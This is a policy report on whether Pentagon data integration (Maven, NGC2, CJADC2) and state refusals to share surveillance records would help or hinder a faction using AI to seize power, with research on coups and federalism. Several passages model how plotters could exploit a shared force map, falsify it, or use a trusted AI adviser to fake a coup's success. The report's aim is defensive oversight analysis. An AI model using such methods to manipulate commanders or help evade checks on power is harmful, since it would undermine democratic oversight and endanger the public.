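The services and combatant commands started their own programs to improve how they share data. GAO's list includes these:

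| Organization | Program | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Project Convergence | Using data and communications to act faster and strike farther |
| Navy | Project Overmatch | Keeping widely scattered ships and other naval forces connected |
| Air Force and Space Force | Department of the Air Force Battle Network, which includes the Advanced Battle Management System | Letting commanders direct forces from many separate locations |
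| Indo-Pacific Command | Joint Fires Network | Giving services and allies a shared picture of targets and tools for planning strikes |
| Northern Command | AI-based decision support system | Anticipating, monitoring and responding to "destabilizing activities" in its region |

In April 2025, GAO found that these organizations were pursuing their projects "largely in isolation". The Pentagon had no framework for deciding which investments served CJADC2 or for measuring progress, and officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their work contributed. The Pentagon had declared a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 ready more than a year before GAO's findings (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*).

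Secrecy rules were among the biggest obstacles. Each service can classify its own data but cannot authorize its transfer to networks at other levels of secrecy. Intelligence agencies often withhold their data from the wider military. These rules would slow down a faction as well as a legitimate commander, and the Pentagon is now trying to make them less of an obstacle. In October 2026 it began a pilot program that uses AI to manage classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

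The Army has since moved furthest toward replacing its old battlefield network. Its new system, Next Generation Command and Control, has four layers: applications, data, computing equipment, and the radios and satellite links that carry information. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes trials of rival software from Anduril and Lockheed Martin in two divisions. The Army wants every unit to have access to the same data, whichever company's software it uses. A second supplier would therefore help if one company's application had a hidden flaw, but not if someone corrupted the data that both applications read.

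In September, III Armored Corps became the first unit to start replacing its old network under the Army's new fielding plan. It received only the computing and communications layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*), and heat had caused problems for some hardware during a July test in the Mojave Desert. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule beyond fiscal 2027 and no estimate of the total cost, although it had requested $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 alone. The Army asked for $3.7 billion for this system and a related one for fiscal 2027 (Munoz, *Pentagon budget 2027*).

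### Maven Smart System

Maven is spreading faster than any of the services' own networks. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor. By 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. By September, after months of war with Iran, it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard plans to adopt it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Stanley says Maven has replaced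 "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defense budget. The Pentagon planned to spend about $240 million on joint command software in fiscal 2026. It requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, including over $1.5 billion for Maven, and expects to ask for at least $1.9 billion in each of the next four years, though Congress could provide less. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that officials aim to bring command software "onto a single pane of glass".

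Feinberg also moved Maven out of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had administered it and approved its security. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the CDAO, which also runs GenAI.mil, would take over administration. The office of Emil Michael, who oversees the CDAO, would decide whether Maven is secure enough to operate, so Michael would oversee both the people who run the system and the people who authorize it.

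Maven's users also shared a language model, Claude, which powered all of Maven's language features until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Michael later said the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model. Adding other models would reduce that dependence, but they would still work inside Palantir's software.

All this makes GAO's 2025 account partly out of date, but the networks are still far from fully joined. The Army hoped to link just two divisions on its new system by the end of 2026, according to *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026). Stanley said in September that the military was good at using data in battle but not at understanding its "entire data architecture" or connecting its supply chains.

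### Directing forces with fewer people

The strongest evidence that integration could help a faction comes from a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing an unlawful operation, the chance of exposure would be 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. The real gap is probably smaller, since many of the 2,000 would have seen too little of the operation to know it was unlawful.

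Greater speed also gives the remaining people less time to object. Officials from the same corps told GAO that their targeting team had handled 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 with better AI. Twenty people splitting 5,000 targets over 12-hour shifts would each have about three minutes per target. AI agents could leave people even less to do, and in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to advance the use of AI in targeting and battle management (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

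Maven helps choose targets, but it does not make troops more willing to use force. Pilots and gunners still have to carry out most attacks, and a faction seizing power at home would need soldiers to hold buildings and confront crowds.

Coup plotters might find Maven's map of friendly forces more useful than its list of targets. The map shows where units are, what they can do and what limits them. Plotters who could read it would know which units were close enough to stop them, and could try to send those units elsewhere beforehand.

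Forces inside the United States matter most here, and the country falls within Northern Command's region. Northern Command was among the first five combatant commands covered by Palantir's 2024 contract. The Army has also created a Western Hemisphere Command, under a four-star general at Fort Bragg, to provide Army forces to Northern and Southern Commands. The Congressional Research Service reports that the new command will also include Army forces in the United States that are under the Army secretary's control. These changes have ordinary military purposes, but they put more of the Army's domestic forces under one headquarters.

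A Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. If this command directed robots in operations, rather than only developing and supplying them, it could conflict with Forethought's proposed rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

### Letting more commanders see what is happening

Integration can also expose a plot. With separate networks, a Navy commander might not know that two Army battalions were driving toward the capital. On a shared map, commanders in every service could see the movement within minutes. Officers told Singh that in Ghana's coups, most of them backed whichever side seemed likely to win. Officers who could see that only two battalions had moved would have less reason to join.

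That protection depends on an accurate map. A faction that could add false units to it, or hide real ones, could make a small plot look like a general uprising. If the Army's and the Navy's screens get their information from the same source, comparing them would not reveal the deception.

Shared maps also help less against a president. Other commanders might see troops moving into a city, but the troops would have orders from the lawful chain of command, and the map could not show whether those orders were legal. The commanders could still ask questions earlier, and their records might help a court or Congress later.

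Joined networks can still limit what each user sees and does. GAO describes a security approach called zero trust, in which the system checks every user and device and shows people only the data they have permission to see. CDAO officials told GAO in 2025 that they did not plan a single data store for the whole department. But separate stores protect data much less if one account can search them all.

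Permission to see forces also differs from permission to direct them. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a system for sharing information and a system for command are "two fundamentally different things", and wondered which Maven would become. CSIS's account suggests it is already becoming both, since Pentagon demonstrations show a user choosing a weapon and ordering a strike from the same screen.

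### What the access rules would have to show

Maven could help or hinder a faction, depending on rules that the Pentagon has not published:

| Question | Would help a faction | Would hinder a faction |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see units inside the United States? | Only a small central staff | Commanders in several services, including those nearby |
| Who can send a unit an order? | A top-level user, directly | Only the unit's own commander, with copies to the headquarters above |
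| Who can change the shared map? | One administrator, without anyone knowing | Two separate commands acting together, with the change visible to users |
| Who can suspend accounts? | One office, for a whole service | The central office only with the service's consent, and units keep a backup |
| Who receives the logs? | Only the office that runs the system | Inspectors general and congressional committees too |

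The requirements for CJADC2 could support either design. They include distributing control to subordinate commanders, but also managing "authorities such as rules of engagement", the rules on when troops may use force. If a headquarters could change those rules for every unit at once, a commander might find that the software now allowed something it had forbidden an hour earlier. It would be safer to send the change to each commander, who could question it before putting it into effect.

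As with shared civilian platforms, a president could order both commands to approve a change, so some of the information would also have to reach people outside the chain of command, such as members of Congress or governors.

The National Guard is the hardest case. The fiscal 2027 request includes licenses for the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon body that works with the states' Guard forces, and the Bureau's officers were already taking Maven classes in February 2026. If state Guard units came to rely on Maven during floods or riots, the Pentagon might be able to see where a governor's troops were, or cut off the troops' access to Maven, without taking legal command of them. A governor who expected a confrontation with Washington would want to know who controlled the Guard's accounts.

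Outsiders cannot currently find this out. Most of the CJADC2 planning documents that GAO examined contain classified material, and the plan that assigns missions and forces to the combatant commands is classified. The Pentagon declined to explain the transfer of Maven's administration, citing operations security, and would not describe its "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters" project, for which it wants most of the new Maven money. In November, the CDAO became the SIO on Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the renamed office to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to provide.

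The Pentagon has good reason to keep a live map of American units secret. But, as with GenAI.mil, it could disclose the basic safeguards, including whether a governor controls the Guard's accounts. Congressional committees can examine the classified details in private. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven was starting to raise issues Congress would want to oversee more closely.

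## State and local refusals to share surveillance data

States and cities keep records that the federal government lacks or has only in part, including driver's licenses, voter rolls, food aid applications, and police camera images of passing cars. A faction whose AI can match names and faces across these files could use them to find and follow its opponents. The president could tell federal agencies to stop using Claude, but he cannot give orders to the state officials who keep these records. Since 2025, federal agencies have demanded many of the records, and more than half the states have refused at least one demand.

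### What the anticommandeering rule covers

The Supreme Court applied the rule to police in *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Brady Act, a gun control law, had required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal database was ready. The Court held that Congress cannot make state and local officers run a federal program. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court also applied the rule to state legislatures. New Jersey wanted to lift its ban on sports betting, but a federal law barred states from authorizing it. Justice Alito wrote that the Constitution does not give Congress the power to issue orders directly to states, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Supreme Court Rules for Federalism in Sports Betting Case*.

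Together these cases let a state forbid its own police or licensing office from helping immigration officers. In July 2025 a federal judge relied on them to reject the Trump administration's challenge to Illinois's limits on cooperation. The judge reasoned that treating a refusal to help as unlawful obstruction would turn a state's right to refuse into a duty to help, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

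The rule has gaps that matter for data. *Printz* left open whether Congress can require a state merely to hand over information. States must also obey laws that apply to both public and private bodies, and they cannot stop federal agents from enforcing federal law themselves, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) points out. Because the rule concerns orders, it does not prevent the federal government from issuing a subpoena that a valid statute authorizes, attaching conditions to grants, accepting volunteered data, or buying data from a company.

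Grant conditions also have limits, because Congress, not the president, controls federal spending. In April 2025 Judge William Orrick temporarily stopped the administration from withholding money from 16 cities and counties that limited their help with immigration enforcement, according to the National Constitution Center's *The question of sanctuary jurisdictions returns to the courts*. Higham (2026) reports in *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit Rules* that judges also blocked similar conditions on transportation and homeland security grants that year, and that the administration later dropped both appeals.

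### License plate readers

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph every passing car. Software reads the license plate and stores it with the time and place. A police department can let other departments search its records, so an officer in one town can trace a car across many states. Many departments agree to share because this helps police find stolen cars and kidnappers.

Illinois forbids its police to share plate data for immigration enforcement. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local officers around the country had been searching Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration agents, who had no Flock contract of their own. That August, Illinois's secretary of state announced that an audit had found Customs and Border Protection (CBP) with access to the state's plate data. Flock acknowledged that it had been running a pilot program with federal agencies and paused it. A report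 from October 2025, listed in the UW Center for Human Rights' *Monitoring State Immigration Laws*, found that Flock systems had exposed data from Washington State to immigration enforcement too. (The center is part of the University of Washington.)

A state can limit some of this sharing by telling departments to turn off sharing with federal agencies, or by writing the restriction into Flock's contracts. Favors between officers are harder to prevent. When a local detective runs a plate for a friend at ICE, the log shows the detective's name and whatever reason he or she typed. Officers have also used the cameras for stalking, according to News From The States' *Flock Cameras* (2026). A department that cannot catch misuse by its own staff will probably also miss searches done for someone else.

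Maryland passed some of the broadest laws against giving license plate data to ICE, but *Maryland Built a Legal Wall Against ICE Surveillance Data* (Phillips, 2026) found no published audit showing that they worked as of July 2026. That month, the federal government sued over another Maryland law, the Community Trust Act, which it says unlawfully interferes with immigration enforcement (Curtis, *Trump Administration sues Maryland over ICE enforcement restrictions*).

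### Driver records on Nlets

Police forces in different states look up each other's driver records through Nlets, a nonprofit network that state police agencies manage. About 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada can use it. Democratic members of Congress (2025) warned Democratic governors in a November letter that ICE could search their residents' records without any state employee knowing. In the year to October 2025, Nlets handled more than 290 million requests for driver data. ICE made 292,114 of them, and its investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, made another 605,116.

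Federal agents use the network to choose whom to stop. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026) describes the process based on agents' testimony in court. Agents go to a place where they expect to find immigrants, look up a passing car's license plate to get the owner's name, and check the name against their own databases. This can take a few minutes. Federal courts have frequently found such stops unconstitutional. Forty-one states also share license photos through the network. ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, can reportedly get data from Nlets, though it was unclear in late 2025 whether ICE was using the license photos this way.

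Each state can decide which agencies may search its records. By November 2025 Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Washington had blocked ICE, and Oregon was preparing to. Other states had laws or policies against sharing, but the members of Congress explain why these often failed:

- Many applied only to the motor vehicle department, while the state police run the connection to Nlets.
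- Many restricted what state employees may do, but a computer answers Nlets requests automatically.
- Many banned sharing only for immigration enforcement, and a request does not have to give its purpose.

Washington's experience suggests that blocking only ICE does not keep a state's data from being used in immigration arrests. Federal agencies searched the state's driver data nearly 2.7 million times between January and November 2025, according to Axios' *Driver data used for immigration arrests, UW reveals* (2026). ICE and its investigators made about a third as many searches nationwide over roughly the same period, so most of the searches of Washington's data probably came from other agencies. Of the first nine immigration cases that the UW Center for Human Rights traced to searches of Washington plates, eight began with a CBP search.

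Every agency that searches Nlets has an identifying code. Washington blocked some of these codes to restrict access, but agents then submitted searches under others. By November 11, 2026, the UW Center for Human Rights (2026) had verified 406 immigration arrests that followed a search of Washington plates, up from 64 in late July, and had linked the searches to 44 different codes. Some of the increase may come from researchers finding more court records, but it leaves little doubt that the searches continued after the state tried to stop them. ICE was also still using Maryland driver records for stops and arrests despite a new law limiting its access, according to a report described in *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE* (Zawodny, 2026).

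Washington State could cut off every federal agency's access to its data. Governor Bob Ferguson has been reluctant to go that far because some agencies investigate serious crimes, and his office told The Spokesman-Review that he wanted to protect data without compromising those investigations. The members of Congress suggest a compromise in which state employees review requests from blocked agencies before answering them. Review would slow a murder investigation somewhat, but it would also require an agent checking every van in a parking lot to explain each search. State employees could then refuse requests, which the automated system had prevented them from doing.

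### The commercial drivers' database

States can also lose control of records by storing them together. States share an index of the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 17 million commercial drivers, to stop truck and bus drivers from getting licenses in several states. New York alone consults it about 30,000 times a day. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a trade association to which every state belongs, operates the index.

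In June 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, asked AAMVA for all the records in its national commercial driver database. AAMVA did not tell the states until July 23, according to *DHS demands AAMVA’s national commercial driver database* (2026), by the privacy campaign Papers, Please!. AAMVA first agreed to hand over the records, but after nearly two dozen states objected, it considered leaving out those of any state that refused. The Department of Homeland Security then issued a subpoena, and the safety agency gave AAMVA until August 17 to comply or lose all its federal funding, including about $10 million for the database. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2026) recounted these events when it temporarily blocked the transfer. In September the states won a preliminary injunction, which protects the records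 while the case continues (KIRO 7's *Wash. Attorney General says protections for the state’s drivers’ data are secured* (2026)).

The federal government has a better argument here than in most of these disputes. The Department of Transportation is responsible for the safety of interstate trucking, and says AAMVA runs the database for the federal government under a contract that requires it to provide the records. A state that licenses unqualified drivers endangers people in every state they drive through. Homeland Security said its subpoena was partly about illegal practices at truck driving schools, according to CCJ's *FMCSA, states trade blows over feds' access to 17M CDL records*. But the states allege that the real purpose is immigration enforcement, and the department's statement to Pinder (2026), in *A tussle over driver's license data that could affect NY, NJ commutes*, emphasized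 "illegal aliens" who it said did not know traffic laws or English.

The federal government aimed its threat at AAMVA, an association that depends on federal money, so it did not have to order state officials to do anything. The states found out in time to sue, but Papers, Please! expects a future subpoena to come with a gag order. Such a subpoena could also cover far more people, because California plans to start uploading data on ordinary licenses to AAMVA in 2027. The state learned of the federal demand ten days after Governor Newsom signed the bill allowing the uploads. CalMatters' *As California debated sharing data on drivers* (2026) reports that legislators had already worried about exposing more than a million people to immigration and law enforcement agencies.

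### Food aid and Medicaid

The federal government pays for food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but states take the applications and keep the files. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over names, Social Security numbers, home addresses and immigration statuses going back to 2020, according to CALÓ News. Many states, most of them Republican-led, complied, but twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued.

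Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the department from cutting off SNAP money to the states that refused. She found that the demand was probably unlawful, partly because the administration had said it would use the data for purposes unrelated to running benefit programs (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Secures Second Order Blocking Trump Administration*). The department tried again in November with new security rules. When the states rejected them, it threatened to stop paying their administrative costs (2 News, *Food Aid-SNAP*). On February 26, 2026, Chesney blocked that threat too, holding that the department could not collect the records without a protocol the states had agreed to.

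The department has a legitimate reason to want a national file. If someone claims benefits in both Ohio and Kentucky, neither state can easily find out on its own. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said data from the states that complied showed about 186,000 dead people receiving benefits, though she did not publish the analysis behind the figure. But Chesney found that the department had not adequately shown how disclosure would reduce fraud and waste, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*. A narrower system could check for duplicate claims by comparing scrambled Social Security numbers, without giving the department anyone's address or immigration status.

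The federal government is now pursuing separate suits for SNAP data in Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. In August Chesney declined to stop them, because the law requires enforcement actions to be brought where each state agency is located (Mealey's *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026)). Another judge could read the statute differently, so the states' first victories do not settle the question.

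States could keep their SNAP files on their own computers until they won in court, but they had less control over records from Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. States run Medicaid too, but they routinely send detailed records to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In June 2025, HHS passed data from several states to Homeland Security without asking them. States sued and in August won an order against the sharing, which Delaware News lists among its attorney general's successes. In late December, however, the judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed HHS to share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, while continuing to protect medical information. Because the states had already sent the files, they could only ask a judge to control what one federal department gave another.

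### Voter rolls

Voter rolls contain the names and addresses of nearly everyone who might vote against a president, and in some states their party affiliation. Since September 2025, the Justice Department has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for complete copies of their rolls, including the confidential parts. Federal officials want to run the rolls through a Homeland Security program to look for possible noncitizens, according to News From The States.

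Michigan offered the public version of its voter list but withheld birth dates, driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. The Justice Department cited two election laws that require states to keep accurate rolls, and Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which requires officials to preserve voting records that "come into" their possession and show them to the attorney general on request. Congress passed Title III because Southern officials were hiding or destroying evidence that they had kept Black people from voting.

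On appeal, the department relied only on Title III. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Michigan by two to one. The majority held that Title III covers only records that come into an official's possession. Michigan had created its voter list from other records, the majority reasoned, as a baker creates a cake from flour and eggs. The majority also found that the department had not stated the basis and purpose of its request, which the statute requires. The dissenting judge thought the list did come into the secretary of state's possession when her staff prepared it for her. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Benson* (2026) sets out both sides. In August the full court declined to rehear the case (Michigan Public, *Appeals court denies Trump administration request to reconsider Michigan voter rolls case*, 2026).

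The department has done badly almost everywhere else. By October 16, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of the cases and thrown out the vast majority, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). One state had settled and four cases were undecided. Presidents of both parties had appointed the 26 judges, and Trump had appointed eight of them. Not all the states that refused were Democratic. A judge appointed by George W. Bush rejected the demand to West Virginia, and Georgia's Republican secretary of state won his case in September (Bodinson, *United States of America v. Raffensperger*).

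These rulings mostly interpret statutes, so Congress could overturn many of them with small amendments. The anticommandeering rule might not help the states then, because the Constitution gives Congress unusually wide power over how states run federal elections. A state also cannot refuse a valid search warrant. In January 2026 the FBI seized records of the 2020 election from an elections center in Georgia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Group’s Bid to See More State Voter Data*. The department also did not need to sue every state, since some, such as Texas, voluntarily gave it their full voter rolls.

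The administration is right that noncitizens may not vote in federal elections and that federal law requires states to maintain their voter lists. It could check how well they do so by examining a sample or investigating a state where it has evidence of a problem. Several judges concluded that it had other aims. Cathy Bissoon, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, wrote that officials' public statements revealed a plan for a national voter database "for potential weaponization in future elections".

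### Records already in federal hands

On March 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agencies full access to unclassified records, and to remove internal rules that kept agencies from sharing data with one another. It also called for unfettered access to data from state programs that receive federal money, even when an outside company or association stores it. The Agriculture Department relied on this order when it demanded the SNAP files.

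The order met much less resistance inside the executive branch. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let ICE request taxpayers' addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had long promised unauthorized immigrants confidentiality to encourage them to pay taxes. The acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned after the agreement. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November a federal judge ruled that the IRS had broken the law protecting tax records.

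Homeland Security runs a system called SAVE, which agencies originally used to check the immigration status of individual applicants for benefits. In 2025 the department linked it to Social Security records and allowed officials to check large batches of people at once, including U.S.-born citizens. Later that year, the department reportedly also wanted state driver's license data for the system, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE using Nlets to access state DMV records*.

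The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, and agencies that cannot compare records will miss some of it. The officials who matched the files were following instructions from an elected president, and many surely thought the work was lawful. Separate agencies offered so little protection because their officials answered to the same president. Krause's resignation did not stop the transfer, because the president's appointees could choose someone else to carry it out. They cannot replace a Michigan official who refuses, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge.

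The states' refusals therefore matter more than the federal agencies' separate databases. They have mainly caused delay, which was valuable. The department filed its first suits for voter rolls more than a year before the November 2026 midterms, and most of the states it had sued held those elections without giving up their full lists.

### Buying what a state withholds

A federal agency that cannot get data from a state may be able to buy something similar. Data brokers collect information from apps, credit files, property records and private cameras, and sell it to businesses and governments. For years, ICE has paid companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters for searchable files on people's addresses, relatives and cars. Some of these products include license plate sightings from cameras that private companies mount on their own vehicles, and a law about police cameras does not cover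 those sightings.

The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches might limit such purchases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency can buy the same kind of information without a warrant, and federal agencies have argued that they can.

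Agencies can also use purchased data to search a state's own records. All 50 states let agencies on Nlets search by driver's license number. The members of Congress point out that anyone can easily buy those numbers from brokers, so requiring a number instead of a name may be less of a safeguard than it seems.

States have more power over data brokers than over the federal agencies that buy from them. Maryland's privacy law is among the strictest in the country, and in August 2026 advocates asked the state to investigate brokers that they say violate it by selling data to police and immigration agencies (Joffe-Block (2026), in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*). If Maryland sued and won, brokers might have to remove its residents' data from their products. That would not help people in states without such a law. Brokers' customers also rarely become public,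 so an attorney general may not know whom to sue.

### Willing states and lawful enforcement

Many governors and sheriffs want to cooperate because they agree with the administration's immigration policy or think that cooperation makes their residents safer, and nothing in *Printz* stops them. A faction in Washington could therefore expect to get records from a large part of the country without resistance. Those records would be enough for some purposes, since a list of opponents in 25 states is still dangerous. They would also cover some people from other states, such as a Californian whose car passes a police camera in Texas.

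Refusal can also go too far. Maine, Washington, Oregon and Massachusetts stopped giving federal agents confidential license plates, which hide who owns an undercover car. The Justice Department sued all four, arguing that their policies are unconstitutional and endanger agents. The safety concern is reasonable, because a drug trafficker who can identify an agent's car might follow the agent home. A state that disapproves of immigration raids could withhold plates from the officers who conduct them, but a blanket refusal would also affect agents investigating traffickers.

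In nearly all the data disputes, a state usually cannot tell from a request whether the person asking is enforcing a valid law or abusing power, and a federal officer risks little by giving a false reason. Requiring a judge's signature for sensitive records would help, because the officer would have to describe the investigation under oath. The requirement would slow down the millions of routine searches that police make, so states would have to reserve it for bulk copies, face recognition, and searches that start with a passing car instead of a suspected crime.

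## What past coups and democratic backsliding show about divided power

Rulers who fear their own armies have long split armed force among rivals, and many constitutions split government between a center and its regions. Political scientists have studied how well both work. Their findings, which concern people rather than AI, differ between cases where officers try to overthrow a leader and cases where a leader tries to escape lawful limits.

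### Rival armed forces

A ruler can counterbalance the army with a presidential guard, militia or militarized police force that the generals don't command. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) describes compiling data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

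Separate forces might stop a coup by making it hard to organize, because their commanders rarely meet, or they might give some troops a reason to fight it. A presidential guard, for example, can expect new military rulers to disband it even if it stands aside, so it has a lot to lose. In the sixteen coup attempts De Bruin examined, twelve of which failed, this reason to fight mattered much more than the difficulty of organizing, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

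This is a problem for the case for dispersion, much of which relies on the trouble a faction would have in reaching many separate systems. That resembles the explanation De Bruin found less important. Her evidence suggests that it matters whether anyone in charge of the other systems would have a reason to resist.

De Bruin could not rule out that leaders create new forces because they already expect a coup, which makes it less certain that new forces provoke coups. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police showed no significant effect. Individual cases don't always fit this pattern. In Ghana, the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he had created a presidential guard.

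Gutmann, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, writes that his own statistical work also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which agrees with De Bruin's finding on attempts. He would like to know whether her more encouraging finding, that attempts fail more often with counterbalancing, holds up when counterbalancing is measured in other ways.

### Joining the side that will win

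Officers who belong to neither the plot nor a rival force often decide whether a coup succeeds. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and examined seven in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 through hundreds of hours of interviews. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle decided by firepower or an election decided by public support.

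Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an officer values staying loyal to a government that survives at 0. Joining a successful coup is worth 2, opposing a successful coup costs 3, and joining a failed one costs 10. If the officer thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, joining is better than opposing it when

2p − 10(1 − p) > −3p

This is true when *p* is above 67%. A member of the presidential guard may expect the new rulers to disband the guard whatever it does, so that even joining a successful coup brings a loss of 2. The guard member would then need to be 91% sure before joining. News that persuades most of the army could therefore leave the guard still fighting, as De Bruin found.

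Plotters try to raise everyone's estimate of *p* at once, which Singh calls "making a fact". They bluff officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, as Australian Outlook explains. Seizing the main radio station can help because each officer hears the announcement and knows that the others have heard it too. In the mathematical model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, elites considering a coup overreact to protests precisely because protests are public.

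A channel that the plotters don't control can expose the bluff. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over broadcasting but did not control every channel. President Erdoğan appeared on a private news station by video call and urged his supporters into the streets, and the coup failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites this failure as evidence that Singh overrates the control of information. But the failure may show only that plotters need to control all the important channels, not just the biggest one.

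Coup plotters once used the national radio station to convince officers that a coup was succeeding. They could use a shared AI adviser the same way if officers trusted it and knew that their colleagues were using it too. Separate advisers could expose a false claim of success only if they also drew on separate sources of information.

Contradictory reports can also make a coup bloodier. Loyal commanders need to find out who else is loyal. If two parts of an army believe different accounts, each may think it is on the winning side and fight. De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup attempt in 1965 became a civil war.

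### Does federalism slow an elected leader?

Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power usually do so gradually and without military force. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024), in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, examined 105 democracies between 1974 and 2021. Four of the 18 federal democracies (22%) experienced backsliding, as did 17 of the 87 unitary ones (20%). The federal backsliders declined further and faster on average, and half of them became autocracies, compared with 53% of the unitary backsliders. None of these differences was statistically significant.

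The comparison includes only 18 federal countries, so it could easily miss a real benefit of federalism. If only one of them had experienced backsliding instead of four, the gap with unitary countries (6% against 20%) would still not have been significant on the test that Kaufman and colleagues used. Splitting countries into federal and unitary also puts very different federations in the same group. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also measured how much authority regions had, but again found no significant relationship with backsliding.

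They argue that federalism helps only under two conditions. States must control important functions such as courts, elections and police, and enough states must be in the hands of people independent of the national leader. They compared the four federal countries that had experienced backsliding:

| Country and leader | What the states controlled | Who governed the states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
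| United States, Trump (2017–21) | Elections, their own courts and police | Republicans had full control of 22 of 50 | Still a democracy |
| Brazil, Bolsonaro (2019–23) | Military police, some courts, large budgets | Allies won 13 of 27 governorships, but several broke with him | Still a democracy |
| India, Modi (since 2014) | Limited powers, which the center could sometimes suspend | His party and its partners had 21 of 29 by 2018 | An electoral autocracy by 2019, though some experts disagree |
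| Venezuela, Chávez and Maduro (since 1999) | Little money, and no control over courts or elections | The opposition won only two governorships in 2004 | An autocracy |

The United States and Brazil largely met both conditions, while India and Venezuela met neither. This pattern fits the argument, but these four cases cannot show which condition matters more, because no country met only one.

In the 2020 US presidential election, the 22 states that Republicans fully controlled had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 needed to win. Trump and his allies lost 61 of their 62 lawsuits over the result, most of them in state courts. Some Republicans also refused to help, including Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, who rejected Trump's request to "find" 11,780 votes. Months before the election, *Federalism for the Worst Case* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman, 2020) had argued that scholars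 were overlooking federalism as a protection against authoritarianism.

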